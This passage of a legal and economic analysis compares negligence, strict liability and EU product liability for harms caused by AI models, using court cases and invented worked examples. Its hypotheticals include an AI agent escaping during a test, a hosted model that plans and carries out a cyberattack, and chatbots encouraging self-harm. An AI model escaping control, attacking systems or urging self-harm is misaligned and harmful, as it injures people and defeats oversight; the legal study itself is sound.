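She still has to prove that the chatbot contributed to the injury. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version in which, after a malfunction, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. The table assumes that the parent has already proved causation.

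| Rule | Do the conversations alone get her to the jury? | Who wins if care and carelessness seem equally likely? | Does proof of reasonable care free the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Not necessarily | The developer | Yes |
| Malfunction rule | Yes | The developer | Yes |
| Stronger malfunction rule | Yes | The parent | Yes |
| Strict liability | Yes | The parent | No |

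The stronger version reverses the burden of proof for a limited class of cases. Once the parent had shown a malfunction, the developer would have to prove it was not at fault, which is roughly the position of every victim under Article 1064 of the Russian code. The milder version has nearly the same effect in practice, because if the developer offered no evidence, the jury would have only the conversations to consider. The developer would have to open its records, as a defendant in Russia or Portugal would.

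Ramakrishnan expects that most parents in such cases could eventually find evidence of carelessness. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, for instance, alleges that the company rushed the chatbot to market over its own safety researchers' objections. But finding such evidence costs money, and the prospect of a long lawsuit lowers the settlement a parent can get. Experts are also scarce. Many people at the leading independent testing organisations used to work for frontier developers, and some probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on the developers for access to models.

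The rule does not cover every harmful answer. Ramakrishnan contrasts a chatbot that urges a user to kill himself with one that discusses suicide with a lawyer who truthfully says he is researching AI liability. If the lawyer later used something he had learned to kill himself, the chatbot would not have malfunctioned, and his family would need other evidence of carelessness. A medical model malfunctions if it invents plainly false information, but not if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. The rule would therefore do little for the patient in the modified-model case. It would help the victims of the July escape more, because a person who broke into those servers would have committed a crime.

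### What the new EU directive covers

Product liability would let the parent win without proving carelessness, provided that the chatbot is a product. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the developer's servers. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive until someone modifies it substantially.

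A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release, and the needs of the group it is meant for. A chatbot marketed to people in distress would therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that drafts invoices. The parent could claim for her child's death or bodily injury, and for medically recognised psychological harm.

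The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes the difficult parts easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence and, Reed Smith notes, to present it in an understandable form. The court presumes a defect if the developer refuses to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. It may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

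The directive's presumption about obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's rule but is better for the parent. Under his rule, the developer can still win by showing that it took reasonable care. Under the directive, the developer has to show that the chatbot was not defective, and showing that it tested the chatbot carefully is not enough.

The directive also covers defects that arise after release. Manufacturers used to escape liability for these, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that faulty updates and missing security updates can now make a manufacturer liable for as long as it controls the software. A developer that hosts its own model keeps that control, so it could be liable years after the first release for an update that made its chatbot more willing to encourage self-harm.

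A chatbot's developer might still argue that the chatbot's words are mere information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product although it had printed dangerously wrong health advice. The better answer is that the software composes its words for one user, so they are part of how the product works. No ruling under the new directive yet confirms this.

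### Where the directive is in force

A directive binds governments, so a victim generally cannot rely on it against a private company until her own country has put it into national law. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had done so: Hungary, whose parliament acted in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia, which followed in June and July 2026.

Germany has since joined them. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the bill passed that week. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December and let consumers claim for lost data. Januschewsky found on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before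 parliament.

When Reed Smith did its survey, the Netherlands and Slovakia were close to adoption, France had not published a draft, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A Spanish parent may therefore have to rely on the old statute after 9 December, although Spanish judges must interpret it in line with the new directive as far as they can.

### Harms and releases that product liability misses

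Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, so neither Hugging Face nor the hospital in the misuse case could recover. The patient whose treatment was delayed could sue, but would have to show that the model's safeguards were defective.

Purely financial loss does not count either, though it may be the loss that many users of AI agents fear most. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money that the agent loses.

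The test-escape case also falls outside the directive because a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service. A claimant might argue that a developer puts a model into service when it first uses it in its own business, but the directive counts only a first use inside the EU, and it is doubtful that a laboratory test would qualify even there. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm caused during testing. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a split in the European Parliament over whether to revive the idea of separate AI liability rules.

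American product liability has the same gap, since it applies only to products that someone sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan gives another example, in which a developer guards a model's weights so badly that an employee steals them and uses the model to kill people. Nobody has sold anything, so product liability would not apply, but a negligence claim is possible. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that those who keep anthrax must take care to prevent others from stealing it and using it to kill.

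The directive may not cover some open-weight models, because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would usually be exempt, but a developer that supplies its model in exchange for money or users' personal data would not. The exemption is harder to apply to a company that gives its weights away partly to attract customers to its paid services, and courts will have to decide whether that makes the release commercial.

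In the modified-model case, the patient could at least sue the clinic without proving fault, even if the open-source exception protected the developer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer, and a clinic that retrains a model to read test results has probably done both.

### Garcia and the Hangzhou ruling

Courts have so far considered chatbot harm mainly under fault and product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's negligence and product liability claims over her teenage child's suicide go ahead. The judge treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction is hard to apply when the alleged defect is that the chatbot tends to say dangerous things.

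*Garcia* supports product liability only modestly. The judge had to assume the mother's allegations were true, and the ruling does not bind other courts. According to Ramakrishnan's notes, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, along with four related cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or its developer careless. But negligence claims over software can succeed at trial. In March a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user, as Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

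A Chinese court took the opposite view of what a chatbot is. In June 2025, a user asked an AI app about university admissions and received the wrong address for a campus. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the app kept saying the address was correct, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested that the user sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost.

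The dismissal probably came in December 2025, and neither side appealed. Liang dates it to January 2026, but Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that the court published the case on 29 December 2025. A January article on the news site Sixth Tone also placed the dismissal in the previous month.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* describes a case in which the court had to decide whether the app's promise bound the developer as its own declaration of intent, and whether strict product liability applied. The court held that strict product liability did not apply because generative AI is a service. The user therefore had to prove fault and actual harm, and the developer was not liable. The ruling clearly rejects product liability for ordinary wrong answers, but it is weaker authority for the chatbot case, because giving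 a false address is very different from encouraging self-harm.

China's Supreme People's Court has since made fault the general rule for harm caused by AI. Zhao explains that under the court's opinions of 7 September 2026, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions the parties took, and how well they could foresee and control the risk. The court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. The fault rule does not apply where existing law provides otherwise, and the Civil Code imposes liability without fault for some highly dangerous activities. A victim of an escaped AI agent could try to use that exception, but the new guidance generally favors requiring fault.

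### When nobody knows what care requires

Advocates of strict liability reply that lack of care is hardest to prove where the science is least settled. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent".

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He has found no AI developer that has defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable. In its answer in *Raine*, for example, OpenAI relies on how thorough its testing was. A developer that admitted it could not control a serious danger would risk punishment by a jury.

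A negligence claim works when the developer knew that a serious danger remained. It works less well when the known risk seemed small and the benefits large, because a careful company could reasonably have gone ahead. If the model then causes harm in a way nobody foresaw, the victim bears the loss. Ramakrishnan might accept that outcome to keep useful models available, but the victim may not have benefited from them.

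Weil sees a similar problem with causation. A claimant who proves that the developer carelessly skipped safety tests must also show that those tests would have prevented her injury. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeal court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. But judges are most willing to relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong, and that evidence is likely to be weak where experts disagree about which tests a careful developer would run.

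The malfunction rule narrows the gap, because behaviour such as theft or encouraging suicide would be enough to get the victim's case to a jury, even if no expert could explain why the model did it. The victim could still lose if the developer had followed the best practice of the time.

European product liability has a similar problem, because the development-risk defence frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. After *Garcia* and the suits against OpenAI, a developer could hardly argue that nobody knew chatbots might encourage self-harm. The argument would be more plausible for a new kind of behaviour in a new model. Companies that build frontier models hold much of the most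 advanced knowledge about them, so a claimant would depend on disclosure to rebut the defence.

The directive lets member states depart from this defence. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps it, except for genetically engineered products, while Finland will continue to exclude it altogether. If a chatbot injured one user in Helsinki and another in Berlin through a defect nobody could have discovered, only the user in Helsinki could recover under product liability.

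## Harm that comes through someone else's use of the model

In three of the four test cases, someone other than the developer makes a choice that leads to the harm. A criminal picks a hospital to attack, a clinic retrains a model, and a distressed user acts on what a chatbot wrote. Each is an intervening act, meaning conduct by the victim or a third person that comes between the defendant's activity and the harm. In every legal system, some intervening acts relieve the defendant of liability. Under Russian and French law, this depends mostly on who had control when the harm occurred, while Italian and common-law judges ask whether the other person's act was a separate cause or part of the danger the defendant created.

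### Stolen and borrowed cars

Under both Article 1079 and *Franck*, a thief who takes a car becomes liable for it, although a Russian holder who was partly to blame for the theft may have to pay too. Two recent Russian cases concern people who had permission to drive. In the first, decided in May 2024, a son crashed his father's Mazda while driving it under a power of attorney (Supreme Court of the Russian Federation, 2024). The lower courts made the father pay because nobody had insured the son's liability. The Supreme Court set their rulings aside. It held that a person is liable if he had a legal right to use the source of danger, actually possessed it and was using it when the harm occurred. An owner who proves that he lawfully transferred possession is not liable. The court added that possession is lawful if it has a legal basis, such as a lease, whether or not the driver obeys the traffic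 rules.

In the second case, the lower courts had ordered a wife to pay almost 1.9 million roubles for her husband's crash because the car was registered in her name. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation (2025) sent the case back because property a couple acquires during marriage normally belongs to both spouses, and either may lawfully possess it.

These rulings strengthen the developer's position in the modified-model case. The clinic has a licence to use the weights, possesses its own copy and was using it when it missed the disease. Even if the licence forbids medical use, the developer can argue that breaking that term is like speeding in a borrowed car, which does not make the lender liable again. It does not matter that the developer's name is still on the model.

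In the misuse case, different parties meet the three requirements. The criminal was using the model but never possessed it, while the developer possessed it but did not choose the target. A court could find that the developer was also using the model, because its machines carried out the attack, but no Russian ruling on cars settles this question.

French law leads to a similar argument about control, and then to the question of whether the criminal's act was an external cause. The act frees the developer from liability only if the developer could neither foresee nor prevent it. Otherwise the developer must pay the hospital in full and try to recover the money from the criminal.

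### Acts the defendant should have expected

In Italy, a third party's conduct seldom relieves the defendant of liability. The tobacco ruling suggests that even the victim's own choice may not do so, since smokers choose to smoke. A developer sued over someone else's misuse of a model would therefore do better to argue that hosting the model is not a dangerous activity.

English judges let the act of a stranger defeat a claim under *Rylands*. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody had deliberately blocked a top-floor basin and left the tap running, and the occupier was not strictly liable for the flooded stock below. A defendant who should have foreseen the danger can still be liable in negligence. In *Northwestern Utilities v London Guarantee* (1936), a Canadian city's sewer works had damaged a gas main, and the escaping gas burned down a hotel. The gas company escaped strict liability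 but had to pay for negligence, because it should have foreseen the danger and checked its pipes. A developer that knows people are trying to get past its safeguards must similarly watch for such attempts, at least if the court recognises a duty of care to the victim.

### Stolen explosives and fertiliser

On 7 December 1973, four young men blew up an explosives storehouse outside Anchorage, apparently to hide an earlier theft. About 80,000 pounds of explosives went off, damaging buildings two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held both the company that leased the storehouse and the company that ran it strictly liable for the damage.

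The companies argued that the crime should relieve them of liability. The court replied that an intervening act does so only if, in hindsight, it seems highly extraordinary that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. The companies knew that thieves had broken into their explosives stores at least six times before. An explosion was also the very harm that makes storing explosives dangerous. The court reasoned that strict liability would lose its purpose if victims had to show that the companies could have foreseen the details of the crime.

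A lawsuit over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, had the opposite result. Victims sued the chemical company ICI, alleging that the bombers had used its explosive-grade ammonium nitrate, which a farm cooperative in Kansas had sold as fertiliser. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc* (1996), a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the bombing broke the chain of causation. Under Oklahoma law, an outside act breaks the chain if it is independent of the defendant's conduct, sufficient by itself to cause the harm and not reasonably foreseeable.

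To show that the attack was foreseeable, the victims alleged that two ICI employees had attended a symposium in the early 1970s at which a speaker warned that someone could drive a 20-ton lorry load of the chemical into a town. The judge accepted that ICI could have foreseen an attack somewhere in the United States, but thought this too general, because a farm cooperative's customers are usually farmers. In 1998 the appeal court also found ICI not liable, according to LexPlug's summary of the decision, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*.

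The two cases are compatible. The Alaskan companies still had the explosives when the thieves came, while ICI had sold its fertiliser and no longer controlled it. The Oklahoma ruling on causation also concerned negligence and product liability, not strict liability for a dangerous activity. A hosted model is more like the stored explosives, and open weights are more like the fertiliser after its sale.

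In the misuse case, the hospital would therefore rely on *Yukon*. The developer would answer that the Supreme Court of Alaska treated explosives as a special case, settled by more than a century of decisions. The court also said that the six factors of the Second Restatement might still be necessary for unusual hazards. The developer could add that, under *Burkett*, the danger must be inherent in the activity. The hospital has a good reply if the model is unusually skilled at hacking, because a cyberattack is then the harm that makes hosting the model dangerous.

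Foreseeability also matters in negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect developers to have difficulty calling misuse unforeseeable when they have publicly warned about it. They add that judges sometimes call harm unforeseeable when they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay for it, and that states may divide over AI misuse as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings. *Gaines-Tabb* gives reason to doubt that general warnings will be enough to establish foreseeability, because a developer's statement that models may help hackers resembles the speech at the symposium. Evidence that criminals have already used the same model for real attacks would be much closer to the six break-ins.

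### The four cases compared

The table gives the likely result for the developer under each rule, assuming that the rule can apply to software and compensates the victim's type of loss.

| Rule | Misuse | Test escape | Modified model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Article 1079 | Unsettled | Liable | Not liable | Not liable if the user intended the harm |
| Italy, Article 2050 | Unsettled | Liable unless it took every suitable measure | Not liable | Unsettled |
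| France, custody | Unsettled | Liable | Not liable | Unsettled |
| United States, abnormally dangerous activities | Unsettled | Unsettled | Not liable | Not liable |
| Negligence | Not liable | Liable if careless | Not liable unless careless | Unsettled |
| EU product liability | Unsettled | Not liable | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Germany has no strict liability statute that covers these cases, and the English rule in *Rylands* covers none of them because it protects only interests in land. Victims would have to rely on negligence in England, and on negligence or product liability in Germany.

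The test escape is the easiest case for every rule except product liability, because nobody else's choice comes between the developer and the harm. The developer trained the model, set the task and ran the test. Product liability does not apply because the developer had not put the model on the market. The American result is nevertheless unsettled, because a judge may think a careful company could have prevented the escape.

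In the misuse case, the outcome is clearest under negligence. The safeguards met the industry standard, so the hospital would probably lose unless it could show that the whole industry was careless. The French outcome is unsettled, partly because the 2018 ruling may require people harmed by a model already on the market to sue under product liability instead of custody. Under the new EU directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. The injured patient would still have to prove that the model is defective because a determined criminal can get past its safeguards.

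Most rules favour the developer in the modified-model case, because the clinic possesses and runs its own copy. Under product liability, the result depends on whether the error was already in the original weights and whether the open-source software exception applies.

The chatbot case depends on how each system treats the victim's own act. In Russia, the victim's intent is a complete defence, while in France self-harm frees the custodian only if it was unforeseeable and irresistible. In Italy, if the court found that running a chatbot is dangerous, the developer would have to show that the user's decision ruled out any causal link with the conversations. American claimants would probably fail because chatbot use is so common.

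### Should a developer pay for all misuse?

Ramakrishnan's two examples, the coding tutor whose pupil becomes a thief and the university that retrains a model carelessly, make it hard to argue that a developer should pay whenever its model contributed to the harm. He doubts that any court would go that far. American courts have been cautious even in negligence cases. They have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

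He also argues that developers could not insure against such a wide range of uses. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer of a non-defective component liable for a defective product that another company had built with it, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against such unknown risks. The comparison fits the university's case well if the model was sound until the university retrained it. It does not help a developer whose original weights already contained the error, because the component itself was then defective.

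Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to hold, as some people in the industry do, that only particular applications should give rise to liability, never the underlying model. He would leave room for a claim against a developer whose chatbot gave a suicidal user information that helped him kill himself, if the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress.

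Supporters of strict liability can reply, with good reason, that only the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for every user at once. A hospital can strengthen its own network, but a better safeguard in the model may stop the same attack on every hospital. Some abilities are also dangerous in large part because people can misuse them. If developers were strictly liable for a model's ability to break into computers but excused whenever a person gave the order, strict liability would not cover many of the attacks that people fear.

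This reply does not apply to the coding tutor, because a safeguard that blocks an attack on a hospital cannot identify which beginner will later become a thief. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it could do little to reduce the risk except make the tutor teach less. The argument from control also favours the developer in the university's case, because the university chose the training data and could test the resulting model on its own patients' records.

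Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a claimant would have to argue that publishing this particular model was itself the dangerous act. That argument is hard to make if the only danger is that a clinic might retrain the model badly.

The examples therefore rule out strict liability for all misuse, but not a rule limited to attacks that a hosted model carries out using a dangerous ability. Under that rule, the developer would be liable for an attack its model planned and carried out, even if its safeguards were as good as any other developer's.

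### When several models could have helped

A hospital may know that an AI model helped the criminal but not know which model. Under ordinary rules of proof, its claim against each developer would fail unless it could show that the developer's model was more likely than not the one used.

Courts have relaxed the requirement to prove causation where each defendant might have caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California had carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. Section 830 of the German Civil Code similarly makes everyone involved jointly liable if any of them could have caused the damage and nobody can tell who did.

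The drug DES harmed daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy, and the daughters often could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which Ramakrishnan cites, California's highest court allowed them to recover from manufacturers according to market share. In 2009 the French Cour de cassation instead required each manufacturer to prove that its own product was not the cause.

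Market share is a poor basis for dividing liability among AI developers. The manufacturers of DES sold much the same drug, so a company's sales were a fair guide to how much harm it had done. A developer's share of chatbot subscriptions is a poor guide to how often criminals use its models, and people can copy open weights without buying anything.

The Principles of European Tort Law suggest another solution, which is to make each developer liable in proportion to the likelihood that its model was a cause. Suppose the attack cost the hospital €1 million and, on the evidence, there is a 50% chance that the criminal used developer A's model, a 30% chance that he used developer B's, and a 20% chance that he used only public hacking tools. Under the ordinary rule the hospital recovers nothing, because neither model is more likely than not to be the cause. Under proportional liability, A pays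 €500,000, B pays €300,000, and the hospital bears the remaining €200,000. The rule for the two hunters would not clearly help, because it assumes that one of the defendants did the damage, and here there is a 20% chance that neither did.

Strict liability removes one difficulty with these rules. Both hunters had been careless, and the German rule likewise applies only if each person would be liable had he caused the damage. In negligence, a developer with excellent safeguards could therefore fall outside the group of potentially liable defendants, and the hospital might then be unable to hold anyone liable. Under strict liability, developers would remain in that group whether or not they had been careful.

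Lawyers have also debated whether the possible causes must be close together in time and place. This condition would exclude most AI cases, since developers release their models in different years and countries, and it would not help show which of them caused the harm. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group recommended a more flexible approach, easing the burden of proof according to factors such as how likely the technology was to have contributed, how well anyone could trace its workings afterwards and who had access to the data.

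### When the criminal could have found help elsewhere

Sometimes the developer's logs prove that the criminal used its model, but another model or a public manual would have given him the same help. Van der Merwe and colleagues avoid this problem in their misuse example by assuming that the criminal could not have made his computer worm without the model, and that reasonably effective safeguards would have stopped him. As comparable models spread, fewer victims will be able to prove this.

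A developer would argue that if its model had refused, the criminal would have found help elsewhere. But if every developer could argue this, the existence of several dangerous models would protect them all from liability. A court could compare the case to one in which a fire burns down a house an hour before a second fire would have reached it. Whoever negligently started the first fire is still liable, and the model that planned the attack resembles that fire. The comparison is weaker if the model only summarised a manual that the criminal could have read himself, because its help then made little difference.

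In negligence cases, judges can be lenient about proof of causation once the defendant's carelessness is clear. Ramakrishnan gives the example of *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). A sailor fell into the sea, and the captain made no attempt to save him. By then, nobody on board had seen the man for over five hours. The defendant had to pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the man. Courts also often presume that a victim would have followed a warning if the defendant had given one.

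Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency about causation to matter when a model may have made a cyberattack possible, or when a child who was already mentally ill kills himself after talking to a chatbot. He thinks judges might be stricter about causation under strict liability because they would have no finding of carelessness to justify relaxing the requirement, though he admits that this is speculative. A legislature that adopted strict liability could avoid the problem by writing a presumption of causation into the statute.

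The available evidence depends on how the developer releases the model. Hosted access can leave logs, whereas a criminal who runs open weights on his own computer may leave no record that the victim can obtain. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release, but argues that negligence law at least counters that incentive, since a court can find it careless to publish a dangerous model without good reason. However, a hospital that cannot show which model the criminal used will have difficulty suing anyone for publishing it carelessly, unless the court also relaxes the requirement to prove causation.

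## How each rule changes what a developer spends on safety

Liability rules decide who pays after an accident, and they also give a developer that expects to pay a reason to prevent one. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) set out the standard way to compare fault and strict liability by these incentives. The measure is the benefits of an activity minus the cost of precautions and of the accidents that still happen. It leaves out lawyers' fees and the question of who deserves to bear a loss.

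### The cheapest mix of precautions and accidents

Suppose a developer is about to release a hosted model that might cause one large accident. If the developer spends x on safety, the chance of the accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and the accident would cause a loss of L. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of safety plus the expected loss from the accident. In this invented example, L is 1,000, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

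| Spending on safety | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, fault liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 25 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 20 | 1% | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.5% | 5 | 45 | 45 | 40 |

The best amount is 20. Going from 20 to 40 would cost another 20 and prevent expected harm of only 5.

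A strictly liable developer pays for both precautions and accidents, so it spends 20 on precautions, the amount that minimizes the total. The court needs to know only how large the loss was. Under fault liability, the court also has to work out how much the developer should have spent. If it correctly sets that amount at 20, a developer that spends 20 owes no damages, while one that spends less has to pay for accidents too, so the developer again spends 20. This remains true if a careless developer has to pay only for accidents that proper care would have prevented. Spending 10 would then cost it 10 plus expected damages of 15, or 25 in total.

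So both rules lead to the same precautions, but the remaining expected harm of 10 falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under a fault rule.

### Precautions that a court cannot check

Real courts know much less than the court in this example. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) describes a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane because it knows a victim would struggle to prove that a new one was clearly necessary. Under strict liability, the firm replaces the crane if doing so costs less than the accidents it would prevent.

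Much of the work on AI safety resembles the crane example, in that a court can easily check only part of it. Suppose the developer spends its first 10 on tests and filters that leave a written record, and the next 10 on research into why the model sometimes ignores its instructions. A judge could check the tests but would struggle to decide how much research was enough. Under fault liability the developer would therefore spend only 10, and the total cost would be 35 instead of 30. Under strict liability it would still spend 20.

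A court may also demand too much. If it required spending of 40, the developer would do better to spend 20 and pay for any accident, at a total cost of 30. Fault liability would then work like strict liability, which is roughly what happens in Italy when judges insist on every precaution that could have prevented the damage. A standard only slightly too high, say 25, would be worse in one respect, because the developer would meet it and waste the extra 5.

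Victims may also fail to prove carelessness that occurred. If they succeed only 30% of the time, a developer that spends nothing faces expected damages of 15, less than the 20 it would spend on being careful. Reversing the burden of proof removes this incentive to spend nothing. A careless developer cannot prove that it was careful, so spending nothing again costs it 50. A careful developer pays damages only when it fails to prove its care. If that happens one time in ten, its total expected cost is 21.

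A reversed burden therefore improves care without making careful developers pay for most accidents. Its weakness is that developers will prefer precautions they can document. If they could rarely prove their care, even with good records, their costs would approach the 30 they would bear under strict liability.

One advantage of fault liability is that it gives victims more reason to protect themselves when they can, because they may have to bear the loss. Shavell thinks this usually matters little, since pedestrians do not want to be run over whether or not the driver will pay. He accepts that his argument is weaker when only property is at risk. A hospital that expected a developer to cover its recovery costs might keep fewer backups, and a court would reduce the hospital's award only for lapses the court could detect. But hospitals also have to defend themselves against criminals who do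 not use AI, and their patients' safety depends on those defenses, so the effect in the misuse case is probably modest.

### Whether to release the model at all

Economists call the amount spent on safety for each release the care level, and the number of releases or uses the activity level. Fault liability controls the activity level poorly. In an example from Shavell, a careful driver who goes out on a whim has no financial reason to ask whether the trip is worth the risk to others.

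Suppose the release in the example is worth 25 to the developer before it pays for safety. Under fault liability, the developer goes ahead, spends 20 and keeps 5. Under strict liability, the release would cost it 30, so it does not go ahead. If nobody else gains from the release, strict liability gives the right result, because the release would cost society 30 and be worth only 25. Ramakrishnan quotes an English judgment, *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which says that a dangerous machine ought to be suppressed if the profit from using it will not pay for the damage.

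Now suppose other people would gain 10, perhaps because researchers would use the model to find and publish flaws in hospital software. The release is then worth 35 in total and should go ahead. The developer would release the model under fault liability but not under strict liability.

Fault liability gives the right answer here partly by luck, because the benefit of 10 to others equals the expected harm that the developer does not pay for. If others gained only 2, the developer would still go ahead with the release under fault liability, and society would lose 3. Shavell makes the same point about a blasting firm that does $5,000 of harm on each job and brings its neighbours $1,000 of benefits. The firm ought to pay $4,000, so strict liability charges it $1,000 too much and negligence charges it $4,000 too little.

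Shavell proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy equal to the outside benefit. In the AI example, a subsidy of 10 would make the release worth 35 to a developer facing costs of 30, so the developer would go ahead. Without outside benefits, the developer would receive no subsidy and would not go ahead. The subsidies that Weil favours, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, follow the same logic. Ramakrishnan draws instead on the law professor Keith Hylton, who argues that the choice between the two rules should depend on outside benefits as well as outside risks.

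Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how large those benefits are. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, writes that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. Ramakrishnan compares foundation models with the internet and expects much of their value to go to people who never pay the developer. Part of the disagreement is over customers who gain far more than they pay. Weil counts that gain among the benefits captured by developers and customers, but the developer still ignores it when deciding whether a release is profitable. Shavell notes the same problem with a railway that cannot charge each passenger what the journey is worth to him. Ramakrishnan has the better argument here, though it is stronger for a model that finds software flaws than for a companion chatbot whose benefits go mostly to its subscribers.

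Ramakrishnan argues that a court applying negligence may find the release of an AI system careless in itself. He cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that cricket should not be played on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. People accept that drivers take longer routes for the view, but they have not come to accept the release of AI systems that may do serious harm.

This answer works less well for the release worth 25. The project costs 30, so society loses 5, but to establish that, a court would need to know the developer's expected profit, the remaining risk and everyone else's gains. Under strict liability, the developer makes most of that calculation itself.

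The best amount for this developer to spend is still 20, and the remaining expected harm is still 10, however many rivals release similar models. Shavell therefore considers the American common-usage condition a mistake. He finds it in no other country's law and concludes that the advisers to the first Restatement, published in 1938, invented it. His argument assumes that the harm depends only on what this developer does. That is true of harm from an escaped test agent, but it may not be true of harm from misuse, since stopping one release prevents less harm if criminals can use another model.

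### Why subsidised models might still refuse

Ramakrishnan objects that a subsidised developer would still make its model refuse risky requests, and a worked example supports this. Suppose users ask the model for code that tests a computer network for weaknesses. Each answer earns the developer 1 cent and gives other people 10 cents of benefit that the developer cannot charge for. Because a few users are criminals, each answer also causes 3 cents of expected harm. Society gains 8 cents from each answer, but a strictly liable developer loses 2 cents, so it will train the model to refuse.

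A grant for building or releasing the model does not change this calculation, because the developer receives it whether the model answers or refuses. Only a payment of more than 2 cents for each such answer would change it. Under negligence, a developer that was justified in allowing the answer would keep its 1 cent if the court judged correctly.

The government could instead reimburse developers after they paid damages for a justified answer. Ramakrishnan points out that this would amount to a public compensation scheme for AI injuries, in which victims would first have to bring a pointless lawsuit against the developer. He adds that strict liability could affect which customers developers seek. Consumer chatbots reach many people with mental health problems, so a developer might prefer to sell equally profitable services to businesses.

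*In support of “no-fault” civil liability rules for artificial intelligence* (Marchisio, 2021) argues that making producers pay for errors that occur despite sound design discourages AI without making it safer. Marchisio compares the likely result to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests or avoid risky patients for fear of lawsuits. He would replace liability with a compensation scheme when the producer was not negligent and had followed scientifically validated standards.

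Strict liability would leave precautions unchanged if no amount of spending could lower the chance of an accident, but it would still stop releases that do more harm than good. Marchisio's argument leaves out this second effect. Defensive medicine is also weak evidence for keeping fault liability, because American doctors practise it even though they are generally liable only for negligence.

### Paying for only part of the loss

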